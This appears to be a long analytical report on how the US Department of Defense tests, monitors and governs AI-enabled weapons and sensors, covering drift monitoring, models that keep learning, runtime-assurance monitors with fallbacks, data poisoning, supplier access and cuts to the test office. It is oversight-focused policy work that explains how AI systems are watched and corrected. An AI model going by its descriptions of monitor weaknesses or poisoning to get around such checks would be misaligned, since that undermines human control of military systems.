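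The new text is not simply weaker, because the Department of Defense still makes the services responsible for testing any changes after the initial operational test, and the duty to monitor is new. Tests of weapons with AI must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the weapons on new data, since a fault that is slow to correct is also dangerous. Breaking Defense reports that Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, called the revisions "relatively minor clarifications and refinements".

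Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. A modified version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the original approval no longer covers it. The directive doesn't specify numerically how large the difference must be. The Deputy Secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

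All these rules may change. In June 2026, the president ordered an update to the directive, which was due in early September. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

### Triggers and earlier versions in the manual

The operational test manual also covers systems that are not weapons. The Department of Defense requires programme managers to plan for the period after fielding and to include the criteria that will trigger new operational or live-fire testing. The test strategy must list the metrics that testers must remeasure as the system evolves, for instance with new sensors or data feeds. It must also include a plan to monitor for changes in the design or surroundings that may call for more tests. Operational testers must help evaluate the effects on performance of deliberate updates and of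 drift, in which the inputs change while the model stays the same.

The manual doesn't say what the triggers should be. One programme could choose any retraining as its trigger and another only a new aircraft, and both would probably comply. The programme manager is also an awkward choice to write the criteria, because a strict trigger takes money and time from the programme.

Test plans must identify the regression tests each model requires as training continues. The version numbers in those plans are useful only if they cover everything that affects the output. If "detector 4.2" refers only to the parameters, two units using different thresholds could report very different results for the same version.

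The manual's wording on earlier versions is softer. Test organisations must "support" the monitoring and governance of fielded systems, and the manual gives the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode as one example. A programme could presumably comply by installing an automatic alert instead. A commander would then know that the detector was failing but wouldn't have a working one.

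### Slow tests and fast releases

The manual also requires testing to keep pace with the model's development, which full operational tests can hardly do. At two patrols a day, the 299 failure-free patrols needed to demonstrate 99% reliability would take five months. A developer who releases an update every month would be about five versions ahead by then.

Robert Behler, a former director of operational testing, wanted to reach the point of "building software at night and testing it during the day", Federal News Network reported. He promoted automated tests and automated ways of finding and repairing security flaws. *DOD Policy Ignores Machine Learning*, an opinion piece from the military communications association AFCEA, objects that Directive 3000.09 requires extensive testing after any software change. It even claims that AI can eliminate defence software testing. The complaint about delay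 is reasonable, particularly for the 2012 wording. But testers could find the four missed launchers only by running both versions on the same images.

Scaling tests to risk is a compromise, and the manual requires test strategies to draw on an assessment of how much testing the risks justify. A computer can run thousands of hidden images and recorded flights through a detector overnight, so every update can be tested this way. Trained crews and live ranges are scarcer, so a programme can save them for updates that meet a trigger. The manual requires test organisations to automate as much as possible, including regression tests. But automated tests cover only conditions already recorded or simulated, and they can't show how analysts will react to a new version.

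Many small updates can also add up to a large change without any of them triggering a retest. If a programme accepts any update that lowers accuracy by no more than half a percentage point, twelve monthly updates could all pass and together lower accuracy by 6 points. The errors can also change while accuracy stays at 95%. On a 1,000-case test, two updates that each change 54 results could replace all 50 errors from the last operational test with 50 new ones, leaving 100 cases with a different result.

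The programme can prevent this by comparing each new version with both its immediate predecessor and the last version that passed a full operational test. It can then require another full test when the total difference from that last fully tested version reaches a set level, for example disagreement on 8% of cases. The manual doesn't specify which earlier version test plans should use for comparison.

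### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with the same problem in medical devices. It advises manufacturers who alter a device to compare it with the version the agency last cleared, so that small changes can't accumulate unnoticed.

Manufacturers can also get approval for some changes before making them. Congress wrote this option into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the intended changes and assesses their benefits and risks. It also explains how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and release the model, and what results each version must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without a new application, as long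 as the device stays within its intended use. Changes outside the plan may need a new application.

A plan for the vehicle detector might allow retraining every three months on more images of the same kinds of vehicle from the same camera. Each new version would have to score within half a point of the last fully tested version on hidden cases and find every launcher that version found. A new camera, target or use would still require an operational test.

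This would suit routine retraining and leave testers more time for riskier changes. It would help less when an enemy introduces a new kind of netting, because nobody could have described the change in advance. Units would also want that update soonest. The FDA is independent of the manufacturers, whereas the manual leaves the triggers to the programme manager. A military version would therefore need a test agency to approve each plan and a trusted agent to hold the hidden cases. Even then, much would depend on how good the plan's tests are, because the approving body doesn't review each update before release. The FDA's scheme is still too new to offer much evidence of how well this works.

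### The 2026 rules on speed

The Department's rules for commercial models put speed first. *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a memo of January 9, made the Department's 30-day deadline for deploying newly released models a "primary procurement criterion". The Department wants to sustain rapid model updates at every level of the force. It treats test and evaluation as a barrier and judges the risks of moving too slowly to be greater than "the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo requires monthly reports on how fast the Department's leading projects deploy AI, but it does not require retesting a new model before it replaces the old one.

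The operational test manual doesn't fill this gap because it excludes generative AI. Retesting could take considerable work. If the eight vendors on the Department's classified networks each released a model every three months, a new one would arrive about every 11 days. Testers who spent the full 30 days on each model would usually have two or three evaluations in progress.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system on which American forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. The same provision applies to a company preventing the use of a system, which might stop a vendor from withdrawing an old version before the new one has been shown to work. The memorandum also orders standard test methods for national-security AI, including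 methods for sustaining high-security systems, with drafts due for White House review in early October. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes the memorandum's language on testing as a departure from earlier guidance.

However, the memorandum doesn't define a material modification, and an official could approve one without a test. It also directs agencies to adopt the most advanced models rapidly, so the same officials will be under pressure to approve updates quickly.

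In another memo, signed on September 28, Hegseth told officials overseeing counter-drone systems to use earlier test results and to issue interim approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The Department's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says the services will not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk".

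The rule makes sense when a second base buys an identical weapon. It works less well for a retrained model, because often only a test can show whether the change has created a new risk. A service might also argue that the configuration is the same, since only the model's parameters have changed. The Department could avoid that argument by treating every new set of parameters as a new configuration until the model has passed its regression tests.

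## Changing conditions and learning in use after fielding

A detector can become less accurate even when its parameters stay fixed. This problem, called drift, occurs when conditions no longer match the photographs used in training, for example because haze sets in, the enemy buys different trucks, or a commander sends the aircraft to another region. Unlike a frozen model, a model that uses online learning keeps changing its own parameters during use, so test results may describe a version that no longer exists.

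### Monitoring a frozen model

Drift can change the inputs or their correct labels. If haze becomes more common, the detector receives different images, but the correct label for each truck stays the same. If the enemy starts moving ammunition in ordinary white lorries, the images stay the same, but the correct label for those lorries changes from civilian to military. In its developmental guidebook, the Department of Defense lists new missions and enemy reactions among the causes of drift and advises continual monitoring.

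Monitoring starts with a log. For the vehicle detector, a useful log would record the time, place and altitude of each image, a measure of haze, the model version, and the output with its score. According to the guidebook, tracking drift may take instruments that no single mission needs. Designers therefore have to weigh them against everything else that needs space and power on the aircraft.

A program then compares recent inputs with the data that developers and testers used. One simple statistic for this, which banks use to check credit-scoring models, is the population stability index. Engineers sort the inputs into conditions and add up one term for each:

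index = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose 80% of the test images showed clear air and 20% haze, but last month's flights met 40% and 60%.

| Condition | Old share | New share | Term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear air | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.40 × ln(0.5) ≈ 0.28 |
| Haze | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 × ln(3) ≈ 0.44 |
| Index | | | ≈ 0.72 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a rise in one condition can't cancel a fall in another. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 is unimportant and one above 0.25 should be investigated. These limits are banking conventions and are not based on the harm that a missed missile launcher could do.

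Small samples can set off the alarm by chance. If conditions haven't changed and the old data set is large, the index still averages roughly the number of conditions minus one, divided by the number of new images. With 10 equally common conditions and 50 images, that is 0.18, and the index will exceed 0.25 about one time in five. With 5,000 independent images, the average falls to about 0.002, but this figure doesn't apply to 5,000 frames from one hazy afternoon, because they are far from independent.

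A longer period gives more images but delays the alarm. If haze rises overnight from 20% to 60%, an index calculated over the last 30 days first passes 0.25 on day 18, while one calculated over the last 7 days passes it on day 4.

The formula also fails when a condition was missing from the old data, because it then divides by zero. Engineers usually replace the zero with a small number, but the number they choose can determine whether the alarm sounds. If snow appears in 5% of new images, a substitute of 0.0001 gives an index of about 0.31, and 0.001 gives about 0.20. For a condition outside the domain of use, it would be simpler to raise the alarm the first time it appears.

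### Why a changed input need not mean lower accuracy

The index doesn't use correct answers, so it can't measure accuracy. With the clear-air and haze failure rates used earlier, the shift to 60% haze would raise the detector's failure rate from 2.8% to 6.4%. If a detector worked equally well in both conditions, the index would still be 0.72, but the failure rate wouldn't change. In the white lorries example, accuracy would fall while the index stayed at zero.

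Analysts have to label recent images to find out whether accuracy has fallen. Measuring a failure rate of about 6% to within 2 percentage points takes around 575 vehicles. If 1 tile in 100 contains a vehicle, analysts would have to look through about 57,500 tiles. Checking only the tiles that the detector marked would save time, but it would reveal false alarms and none of the misses.

The Defense Innovation Board noted in its supporting document that predictive tools which continually receive new data may have no ground truth for comparison, and that checking the new data may be infeasible too. Acting on a prediction can also make it impossible to check. If a tool predicts an ambush on a road and the convoy takes another route, nobody learns whether the ambush would have happened. Similarly, a mechanic who replaces an engine part because a model predicted its failure doesn't learn whether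 the part would have failed. A programme could track some predictions without acting on them, which is reasonable for a cheap part that is easy to inspect, but not for a predicted ambush.

### Who gets the alarm

The Department of Defense requires test organisations to "enable timely detection of data drift" in fielded systems. Programme managers must also have a strategy to prevent operational data from harming the model's behaviour. The manual doesn't define "timely" or specify which statistic to use or who receives an alarm. A plan for the vehicle detector might specify these as follows.

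| Signal | Who receives it | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altitude or light outside the stated limits | The crew, immediately | They stop relying on the detector |
| Index above 0.25 for a week | The programme's engineers and the test agency | They label a sample of recent images |
| Failure rate in that sample above the requirement | The commander and the programme manager | They restrict its use, or return to an earlier version if that one did better in haze |

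Some alarms should go to the crew and others to an engineer at home. A crew on patrol can do very little about a monthly statistic, but when the aircraft has just flown into snow, sending the alarm only to the engineer would be a worse mistake than sending the crew too many.

Somebody also has to be available to respond. According to the Department of Defense, programmes will need to keep and pay for test teams, tools and facilities that they might have given up after fielding an ordinary system. The department also asks, in its guidebook, whether a programme has metrics for deciding when to retrain. A programme that leaves this decision until there is an alarm may spend weeks debating whether 6.4% is too high.

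### Platforms that cannot store or send logs

A small drone may be unable to keep the evidence needed for monitoring. A six-hour patrol at one image per second produces 21,600 images. At 2 megabytes each, they fill about 43 gigabytes and would take 40 days to send over a link of 100 kilobits per second. Recording each image's conditions and score in 20 bytes would produce 432 kilobytes, which the same link can send in about 35 seconds.

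Such records are enough to calculate the index, but analysts can't label an image that the drone has thrown away, so the drone could also save one image in every 200, chosen at random. This gives 108 images, few enough to fit easily on a memory card. Saving only the images with low scores would leave out mistakes that received high scores.

Even this plan fails if the drone doesn't come back, and the missing logs may be the most important ones. Suppose 60 of 100 flights encounter haze, and half of those drones are lost because they can't detect obstacles. Haze then appears in 30 of the 70 surviving logs, or 43%, and the index comes out at 0.25 instead of 0.72. Engineers should compare the logs with weather reports for all 100 flights. For drones that must keep radio silence or fly only once, testers may have to sample the conditions with a similar drone that does return.

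### Models that go on learning

The Defense Innovation Board considered traditional test methods insufficient for systems that keep learning. If ten vehicles leave the factory with the same model and each model keeps learning in a different place, the vehicles end up with ten different models, and a test of one is weak evidence about the other nine.

There is still a serious case for online learning. The Department of Defense argues in its autonomous-systems guidebook that trustworthy online-learning systems could have significant advantages over static ones, whose responses an enemy can predict. A frozen detector that misses trucks under wet straw will keep missing them until a new version arrives, while an online learner might correct itself in a day if a person or another system flags the error.

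The correction can also introduce errors. An analyst who confirms a false detection teaches the model to repeat it, and an enemy who understands the process can supply misleading examples, perhaps by placing decoys in front of the camera. The manual requires live-fire testing to include such data poisoning.

The guidebook's most worrying example is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning replaces nearly everything the model learned in its original training. The model uses the same parameters for desert, towns and farmland. If it sees only desert for six months, each adjustment improves its results there but may disturb what it learned about towns, and it gets no town images to correct the damage. According to the guidebook, the problem is harder when everyday use leaves out rare but highly important situations.

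Testers therefore have to test how the system learns as well as the model itself. They could take several copies, expose each to a different sequence of terrain, and measure how fast each improves on the new terrain and how much it loses on the old. The spread between copies matters because a fielded vehicle gets only one sequence. The Department of Defense says that regression tests of systems that keep learning must also cover worst-case performance, since an average could hide poor performance in towns.

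### Probing with hypothetical cases

The Defense Innovation Board made two suggestions for systems that keep learning in use. One was to query them automatically with hypothetical cases and check their answers for bias, brittleness, and signs of unwanted behaviour learned from their surroundings. The Board proposed this because nobody can trace all the data that such a system has absorbed.

For the vehicle detector, engineers could copy the parameters every night and run the copy on the same few thousand images of deserts, farms and towns. If the computing setup is repeatable, a different answer on the same image suggests that the model has changed. If the model has begun to fail on 2% of town scenes, testing it on 150 independent town images gives a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. Engineers must stop the model from learning from the test images, or it will gradually memorise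 them.

The Board thought the results could provide "a sufficient history of system operation". They would show when the detector began to forget what it had learned about towns. However, a probe can reveal only the failures that its designers thought to look for, and if a vehicle learns something dangerous in the morning, a nightly check will not detect it until that night. The Board's other suggestion, verification while the system is running, addresses this delay. The Board expected such verification to look very different from the Department's earlier methods and thought it might have "substantial policy implications" for systems that need weapons reviews. Reviewers approve a weapon based on how it behaves, which is difficult if its behaviour may change after approval.

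### Whether armed forces field such systems

Public documents do not show whether any armed force already uses weapons or sensors that learn in the field. In September 2025, the Department of Defense described online learning as a long-term goal and its difficulties as "not yet widespread", which suggests that few, if any, American systems do it. But an armed force would have good reason to keep such a capability secret. The answer also depends on what counts as learning. Radars have long adjusted their detection thresholds to the background noise, but they do so by a fixed formula that engineers can check beforehand.

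US policy does not ban online learning. The Department of Defense's operational test manual provides for it by requiring testers to characterise unexpected behaviour as a system learns from its inputs.

The rules nevertheless suit frozen models much better. The manual's test data are for assessing a model "when intended learning is complete", a point that an online learner never reaches. The manual also excludes reinforcement learning, a natural method for a machine that learns from the results of its own actions. For weapons, Directive 3000.09 could require new software tests after any change, and an online learner may change every minute. A programme manager who wants approval has strong reasons to freeze the model, so for most weapons, policy probably has much the same effect as a ban on online learning.

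A programme can get some of the benefit of learning in use by collecting data in the field, retraining the model at a base, and sending out a new frozen version once it has passed its tests. This is slower, but it gives testers a known model. The Board warned, however, that rapid updates without automatic checks on data and models could let errors accumulate across many applications.

### Runtime assurance

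Runtime assurance is a practical way to verify a system during operation. It can be used with both frozen and learning models because it doesn't require anyone to understand the model. The Department of Defense illustrates it in the developmental guidebook with a learned model and a simpler alternative that run in parallel, and a decision module that chooses between their outputs. The table shows this arrangement for a drone that steers itself through a wooded valley, with the decision module split into its two jobs.

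| Part | Job | In the drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned model | Propose an action, usually a good one | Pick a fast route between the trees |
| Monitor | Judge whether the model is dependable at this moment | Predict the drone's path and its distance from obstacles |
| Switch | Pass on one of the two outputs | Send one command to the motors |
| Fallback | Do a simpler job more dependably | Brake and hover |

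The monitor can check whether the system is in a state that was rare in training, whether the input or output lies outside the range seen in training, and whether a tiny change to the input would alter the output. It could make the last check by running the model on several slightly altered images, which would require extra computing.

Timing decides whether the switch is any use. Suppose the drone flies at 20 metres per second, the fallback brakes at 5 metres per second squared, sensing and switching take 0.3 seconds, and the distance sensor may be wrong by 4 metres:

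distance needed = 20² / (2 × 5) + 20 × 0.3 + 4 = 40 + 6 + 4 = 50 metres

If the sensor does not detect a power line until it is 30 metres away, the drone will hit it. The same calculation gives a safe speed of about 14.7 metres per second for that distance. Engineers can add a safety margin, but the drone will then brake for obstacles it would not have hit, and it may stop too often to get through the valley. The distance for handing control back must also be larger than the distance for taking it away, or the drone will keep switching between the two controllers.

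The guidebook warns that this arrangement can make testing much harder because it adds ways to fail. Testers have to show that the monitor recognises in real time when the model is unreliable, that switching works in both directions, and that the fallback can do the mission adequately. They also have to check for harmful interactions between the parts and confirm that the vehicle can power and cool them all, which may be hard on a small drone.

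In return, testers can show a lower accident rate than they could by flying the learned model alone. Suppose that model would crash on 1 flight in 1,000, the monitor catches 99% of those cases, and the fallback then succeeds 99% of the time:

crash probability = 0.001 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000

Under the zero-failure rule, showing this directly would take about 150,000 flights without a crash. Testing the parts takes roughly 3,000 flights for the model, plus 299 staged dangers for the monitor and 299 for the fallback, all without a failure. Testing the parts can replace the direct test only if the staged dangers resemble the ones the model gets into. Fog that hides a power line from the model's camera will also hide it from a monitor that uses the same camera.

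### Evidence from flight

The best evidence that a monitor and fallback can work in service comes from a system that monitors a human pilot rather than a learned model. Since 2014, US Air Force F-16s have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it takes control from the pilot, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. Its task is unusually clear, though, because the terrain stays as mapped and climbing is nearly always the right response.

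DARPA has also flown machine-learning programs on the X-62A, a modified F-16, as part of the same effort that ran the simulated dogfights of 2020. It reported that engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Safety pilots on board could switch the programs off but never had to during the dogfights. Even 21 flights in a row without a takeover would demonstrate a reliability of only about 87% at 95% confidence, and that calculation assumes the software stayed the same. The dogfights also provide better evidence about the programs than about the safety pilots' ability to take over, since the pilots didn't need to do so.

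### Unseen dangers and missions without a safe fallback

A monitor can respond only to dangers it can sense. The F-16's terrain map, for example, doesn't show other aircraft. No simple program can tell whether the vehicle detector has missed a truck, so runtime assurance is much better suited to steering and flying than to recognising objects. In steering and flying, distance and speed define the danger.

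A person can serve as the fallback, but the guidebook lists attention, fatigue, response time and bias as possible problems for testers to check. An operator who has watched a drone fly itself for five hours may need several seconds to understand what is wrong. At 20 metres per second, the drone would travel 100 metres during a five-second delay, twice the distance the automatic fallback needed.

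Hovering is safe on a test range but dangerous within sight of an enemy gunner. An enemy who learns that the drone stops whenever something comes close can also make it stop, perhaps with a few balloons. Engineers could instead have the drone retreat along the route it has already flown, if nothing has moved into it since.

Some missions have no safe action to fall back on. If a ship's defences are tracking what may be an incoming missile and the monitor flags the learned model as unreliable, holding fire may lose the ship, but firing may bring down an airliner. An older rule-based program could take over, but testers would have to show that it makes this decision well enough in the confusing cases that trigger the switch.

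## Who can require the tests, and who can carry them out

Staging confusing cases for a ship's fallback program or photographing launchers under netting for a hidden test set takes time and money. A programme manager with a deadline will probably do this only if a law, a Department rule or a contract requires it and somebody checks that it was done.

### Which documents bind

| Document | Force | Whom it binds |
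| --- | --- | --- |
| Title 10 of the US Code | Law | The whole Department, including the Secretary |
| Directive 3000.09 and Instruction 5000.98 | Department policy | Every part of the Department |
| Manual 5000.101 | Department procedures | Every part of the Department |
| The Secretary's memos, including the 2026 AI strategy | Orders | The offices they address |
| The 2025 guidebooks and the CDAO's 2024 frameworks | Advice | Nobody |
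| The Defense Innovation Board's 2019 report | Recommendations | Nobody |
| A purchase contract | Enforceable agreement | The supplier and the government |

The Secretary can rewrite or waive the Department's own rules but can't set aside a statute. Of the documents in the table, only the contract obliges a supplier to hand anything over, because the manual applies to the Department's own staff.

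A programme can also turn advice into an obligation. The developmental guidebook suggests searching for a model's worst performance with tests that adapt to earlier results. A programme must run these tests if it writes them into its test strategy and the responsible official approves the strategy.

For programmes on the oversight list of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), that official is the Director. DOT&E approved 28 test strategies and 87 test plans in fiscal year 2025 and refused one of each, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). It often attached conditions to its approval, for example when the planned tests covered too little of the operating environment, including arctic and tropical climates. A programme could expect the same objection if it planned to use a vehicle detector in snow but tested it only in the desert.

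### "Must" and "may include"

The manual's AI rules differ in strength, sometimes within a single page.

| Wording | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| "Must include" | A plan for managing data; tests of the model inside the whole system; the consequences of possible errors |
| "May include" | Tests of the model on its own; repeated training; a hidden test set that grows over time |
| "Should be" | Training, validation and test data that represent real operations |

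Operational testers must therefore test the model as part of the system, but testing it on its own is optional. This priority is sensible because a wrong output does harm only through the rest of the system. But complete missions are expensive, so testers will run few of them. If a fault appears on one mission in 50, a team that flies 30 missions has only a 45% chance of seeing it at all. In a test of the model alone on 2,000 images, a fault that affects one image in 50 would appear about 40 times.

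Developmental testers would normally run the tests on those 2,000 images, but their AI guidance is only a guidebook. A programme that skipped such tests would still have trouble with its test strategy, which must include metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall.

The manual is also inconsistent about data cards and model cards, the short documents that describe a dataset or a trained model. The Department of Defense says test strategies "must" include both, but in the rules on data management it tells programme managers to develop them "as necessary". A manager could cite the second passage to avoid the work.

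The manual lets DOT&E's director approve exceptions for programmes on the oversight list but does not specify who approves them for other programmes. It makes the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment responsible for enforcing it on programmes where that official decides whether to proceed. On other programmes, enforcement depends on the services, which also run those programmes.

Many programmes are not on the list. The manual covers every acquisition route, including the "middle tier", a faster route for prototypes and rapid fielding. In February 2026, according to Military Times, DOT&E oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, even though it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this oversight. The other 95 or so must follow the manual if they contain the kinds of AI it covers, but DOT&E doesn't check their plans.

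### What a team can learn from outside

A test team that can only send images to a model and read its answers can measure the model's accuracy on those images, but other checks need more access.

| What the testers have | What they can now check | What they still can't check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs only | Accuracy on their own images | Whether the developer trained on any of those images |
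| Parameters and model design as well | Which small changes to an image do most harm | Which kinds of scene the developer left out |
| Training and validation data as well | Overlap with the test set, wrong labels, missing conditions | How much a retrained model would differ |
| Training code and settings as well | Variation between training runs | Whether their images resemble the next war |

The second row makes a large practical difference. Suppose testers want to know which pixels of a 100-by-100 image most affect the detector's score. With the parameters, they can calculate the effect of all 10,000 pixels at once, using about as much computation as running the model three times. Without the parameters, they could change one pixel at a time, which takes 10,001 runs. A search for a damaging image might repeat this 20 times. At 50 runs a second, the search takes just over a second per image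 with the parameters and more than an hour without them. Faster methods that don't need the parameters exist, such as attacking a substitute model and trying the same images on the real one, but they can miss weaknesses that testers with the parameters would find.

Testing from outside is realistic in one sense, because an enemy usually works from outside too. But an enemy who recovers a crashed drone may be able to copy the model's parameters from the drone's computer, so the testers should know at least as much about the model as that enemy does.

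Testers cannot verify some of the manual's rules without the training data. The independent test set must share no instance with the training set, and one suggested measure of adequate testing is how similar the two sets are. A team without this data would have to rely on the developer's word for both.

### What suppliers hand over

The access rules are stricter for programme managers than for test organisations. Managers "must" ensure that test organisations get training data, its descriptions and the model's technical specifications. They must also give the programme's test team access to the relevant datasets and trained models, with the rights to use them. Training settings, such as the size of each adjustment during training, appear only in a weaker provision, under which test organisations work with the manager to "inform" contracts. A manager who obtained the data and the model but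 not the settings would probably comply, but the testers would struggle to reproduce the training.

Commercial products are harder to inspect than products made for the Department. The Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, which governs the Department's purchases, directs buyers of commercial software normally to accept the seller's public licence unless it fails to meet their needs. For a language model that runs on the supplier's servers, such a licence typically gives the customer only the model's outputs. Suppliers have a reason to withhold the parameters, since anybody with a copy can run the product without paying. They may also have no right to share some of their training data.

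Little is public about how individual contractors have responded to requests under the manual. Some companies have released parameters for their own reasons. In November 2024, for example, Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies and their contractors, who could run and examine the models on their own computers. Testers could search for damaging inputs, but they couldn't check whether their test questions were in the training data, which Meta did not release.

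The Department could also learn more from its own contracts. In a review of how federal agencies buy AI, GAO found that Defense and three other agencies did not require staff to collect lessons learned, such as which contract terms on data rights or testing had worked. A programme that persuades a supplier to share its training settings may therefore have no routine way to pass the contract wording on to the next.

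The Department's January 2026 AI strategy calls for models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report on responsible AI in the Department. A contract term to that effect gives commanders freedom to use a model but does not give testers access to it.

As a compromise, government testers could run their own code on the supplier's secure computers and take away only the results, or a third party could hold the model's parameters under an agreement. Both arrangements protect the product better than giving the test agency a copy. In the first, though, testers need a way to confirm that the model they test is the one the armed forces will receive.

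### The gaps of 2019

Access is useful only to a team with the tools and skills to use it. In an appendix to the Board's 2019 supporting document, MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, assessed the Department's capacity to test AI. It found too few test tools, no programme for early research on AI testing, poor coordination and missing ground-truth data.

The Department has done the most about tools, having paid for the shared JATIC software and published test frameworks. For autonomous vehicles, testers also need simulated ranges where they can connect the real software and hardware to an artificial environment. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of DOT&E's annual report, still lists a credible range of this kind as something the Department should invest in.

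Early research has also grown, though it is spread across several organisations. In 2019, DARPA began a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, which studied defences against deliberately misleading inputs and produced public tools for evaluating those defences. The Test Resource Management Center, which oversees the Department's test ranges, funds work on testing autonomy and AI. These efforts partly address MITRE's criticism, but they focus mostly on attacks and test technology. There is no obvious sponsor for research on questions such as how many training runs are enough for a reliable comparison.

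The formal structure for coordination has improved, because the CDAO, the Department's AI office, now answers to the same Under Secretary as the developmental test office. But the Responsible AI Working Council, where the services and agencies discuss such problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. According to Military Times, officials in four parts of the Department told GAO that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they faced during the gap. The council has resumed meeting, but it still had no charter when GAO reported, and GAO warned that it could lapse again. As of April 2026, the Department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI.

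The National Academies' 2023 study for the Air Force also found that the service had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI-enabled systems. It recommended that the Air Force appoint a senior officer or civilian to champion the work. That person could settle which of several organisations should write the process, but couldn't supply the missing testers.

Ground truth, the record of what was really there, remains a problem on live ranges. DOT&E wants better equipment for recording the position of everything in a test, whatever the range or platform, so that analysts can reconstruct what happened. Errors in this record limit what a test can show. Suppose a detector's yes-or-no outputs are right 98% of the time, but 3% of the labels are wrong at random:

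measured accuracy = 0.98 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.03 ≈ 95.1%

Even a perfect detector would score only 97%. A programme that required 96% would reject the good detector because of errors in the test labels, and its engineers might spend months looking for a fault in the model.

### Too few people with the right skills

The manual requires each programme's test team to include experts in AI, learning models and data. DOT&E reports that the Department needs more expertise in software integration and data analytics to quantify the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems. DOT&E also plans to study the effect of recent cuts to the test workforce.

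The size of the shortage is hard to determine. GAO recommended that the Department set a timeline for fully defining and identifying its AI workforce, but that recommendation was still open in September 2025. The Department had planned to assign AI job codes by September 2026 but said it needed more money to carry out the recommendation in full.

CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill vacancies in responsible AI while their office was being reorganised. This affects testing directly, because the division with the vacancies was supposed to speed up adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. GAO argued that filling the posts would help the Department meet its own goal of adopting AI faster.

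### The cut in the operational test office

DOT&E lost staff much more suddenly. The table shows GAO's figures for its authorised civilian posts before and after Hegseth's memo of May 27, 2025, with totals added.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
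| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other counts of the earlier staff differ. Military Times gives 126 authorised civilian posts, and a defence official told DefenseScoop that 82 civilians and 12 military personnel worked there. Vacancies could explain the difference between 82 and 89, but not between 89 and 126, since both of those figures are for authorised posts.

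Hegseth gave efficiency as his reason. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), he said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that were not required by statute and slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025). That is about $5 million for each of the 59 posts removed in GAO's table, so most of the saving would have to come from contracts and other activities. The memo ended contractor support within seven days. When work stopped on one support contract, the office's access to test data was disrupted for about two months, according to GAO.

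The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes had finished testing, some had merged or been cancelled, and DOT&E decided that it no longer needed to oversee others. Each remaining post probably still carries more work than before. The number of programmes per post rose from about 3.7 to 4.7, excluding the front office and the unassigned post. This is a rough measure, because a new submarine takes far more effort than a radio, and some of the posts are administrative. Staff also told GAO that they had been given programmes in fields they didn't know.

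The manual appears to have survived these changes, though DOT&E's planned overhaul of test policy could still alter it.

Congress has responded mainly by asking for reviews and new bodies. A Senate committee requested GAO's study of the staff cut, and a separate provision led to a DOT&E report on testing whether AI systems can survive attack. The explanatory statement for the fiscal 2025 defence authorisation act covers a pilot test cell inside the Defense Innovation Unit. The fiscal 2026 act requires a team from across the Department to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework could eventually cover the language models that the manual excludes, if the team has the staff to apply it.

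### Does oversight slow fielding, or does its loss hide faults?

People can die when a delay forces troops to keep using a worse system. Hegseth argued this in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Faster fielding especially suits an AI model that becomes outdated in months and whose outputs are checked by a person. GAO itself found that the reorganisation had streamlined some of DOT&E's processes.

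Combat can also supply evidence before planned tests do. In June 2025, B-2 bombers dropped 14 Massive Ordnance Penetrators, large bombs for buried targets. DOT&E's annual report cites the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as saying that all 14 guided accurately and functioned as intended. The Air Force had not run tests planned for 2021 and 2022 on a modified version with a new fuze, partly because it lacked money and test targets. Under the zero-failure rule, 14 successes demonstrate a reliability of about 81% at 95% confidence, if the drops were independent. This evidence is useful only for the version dropped and the conditions that night. DOT&E removed the modification programme from oversight in July but still recommended that the Air Force fund the remaining fuze tests.

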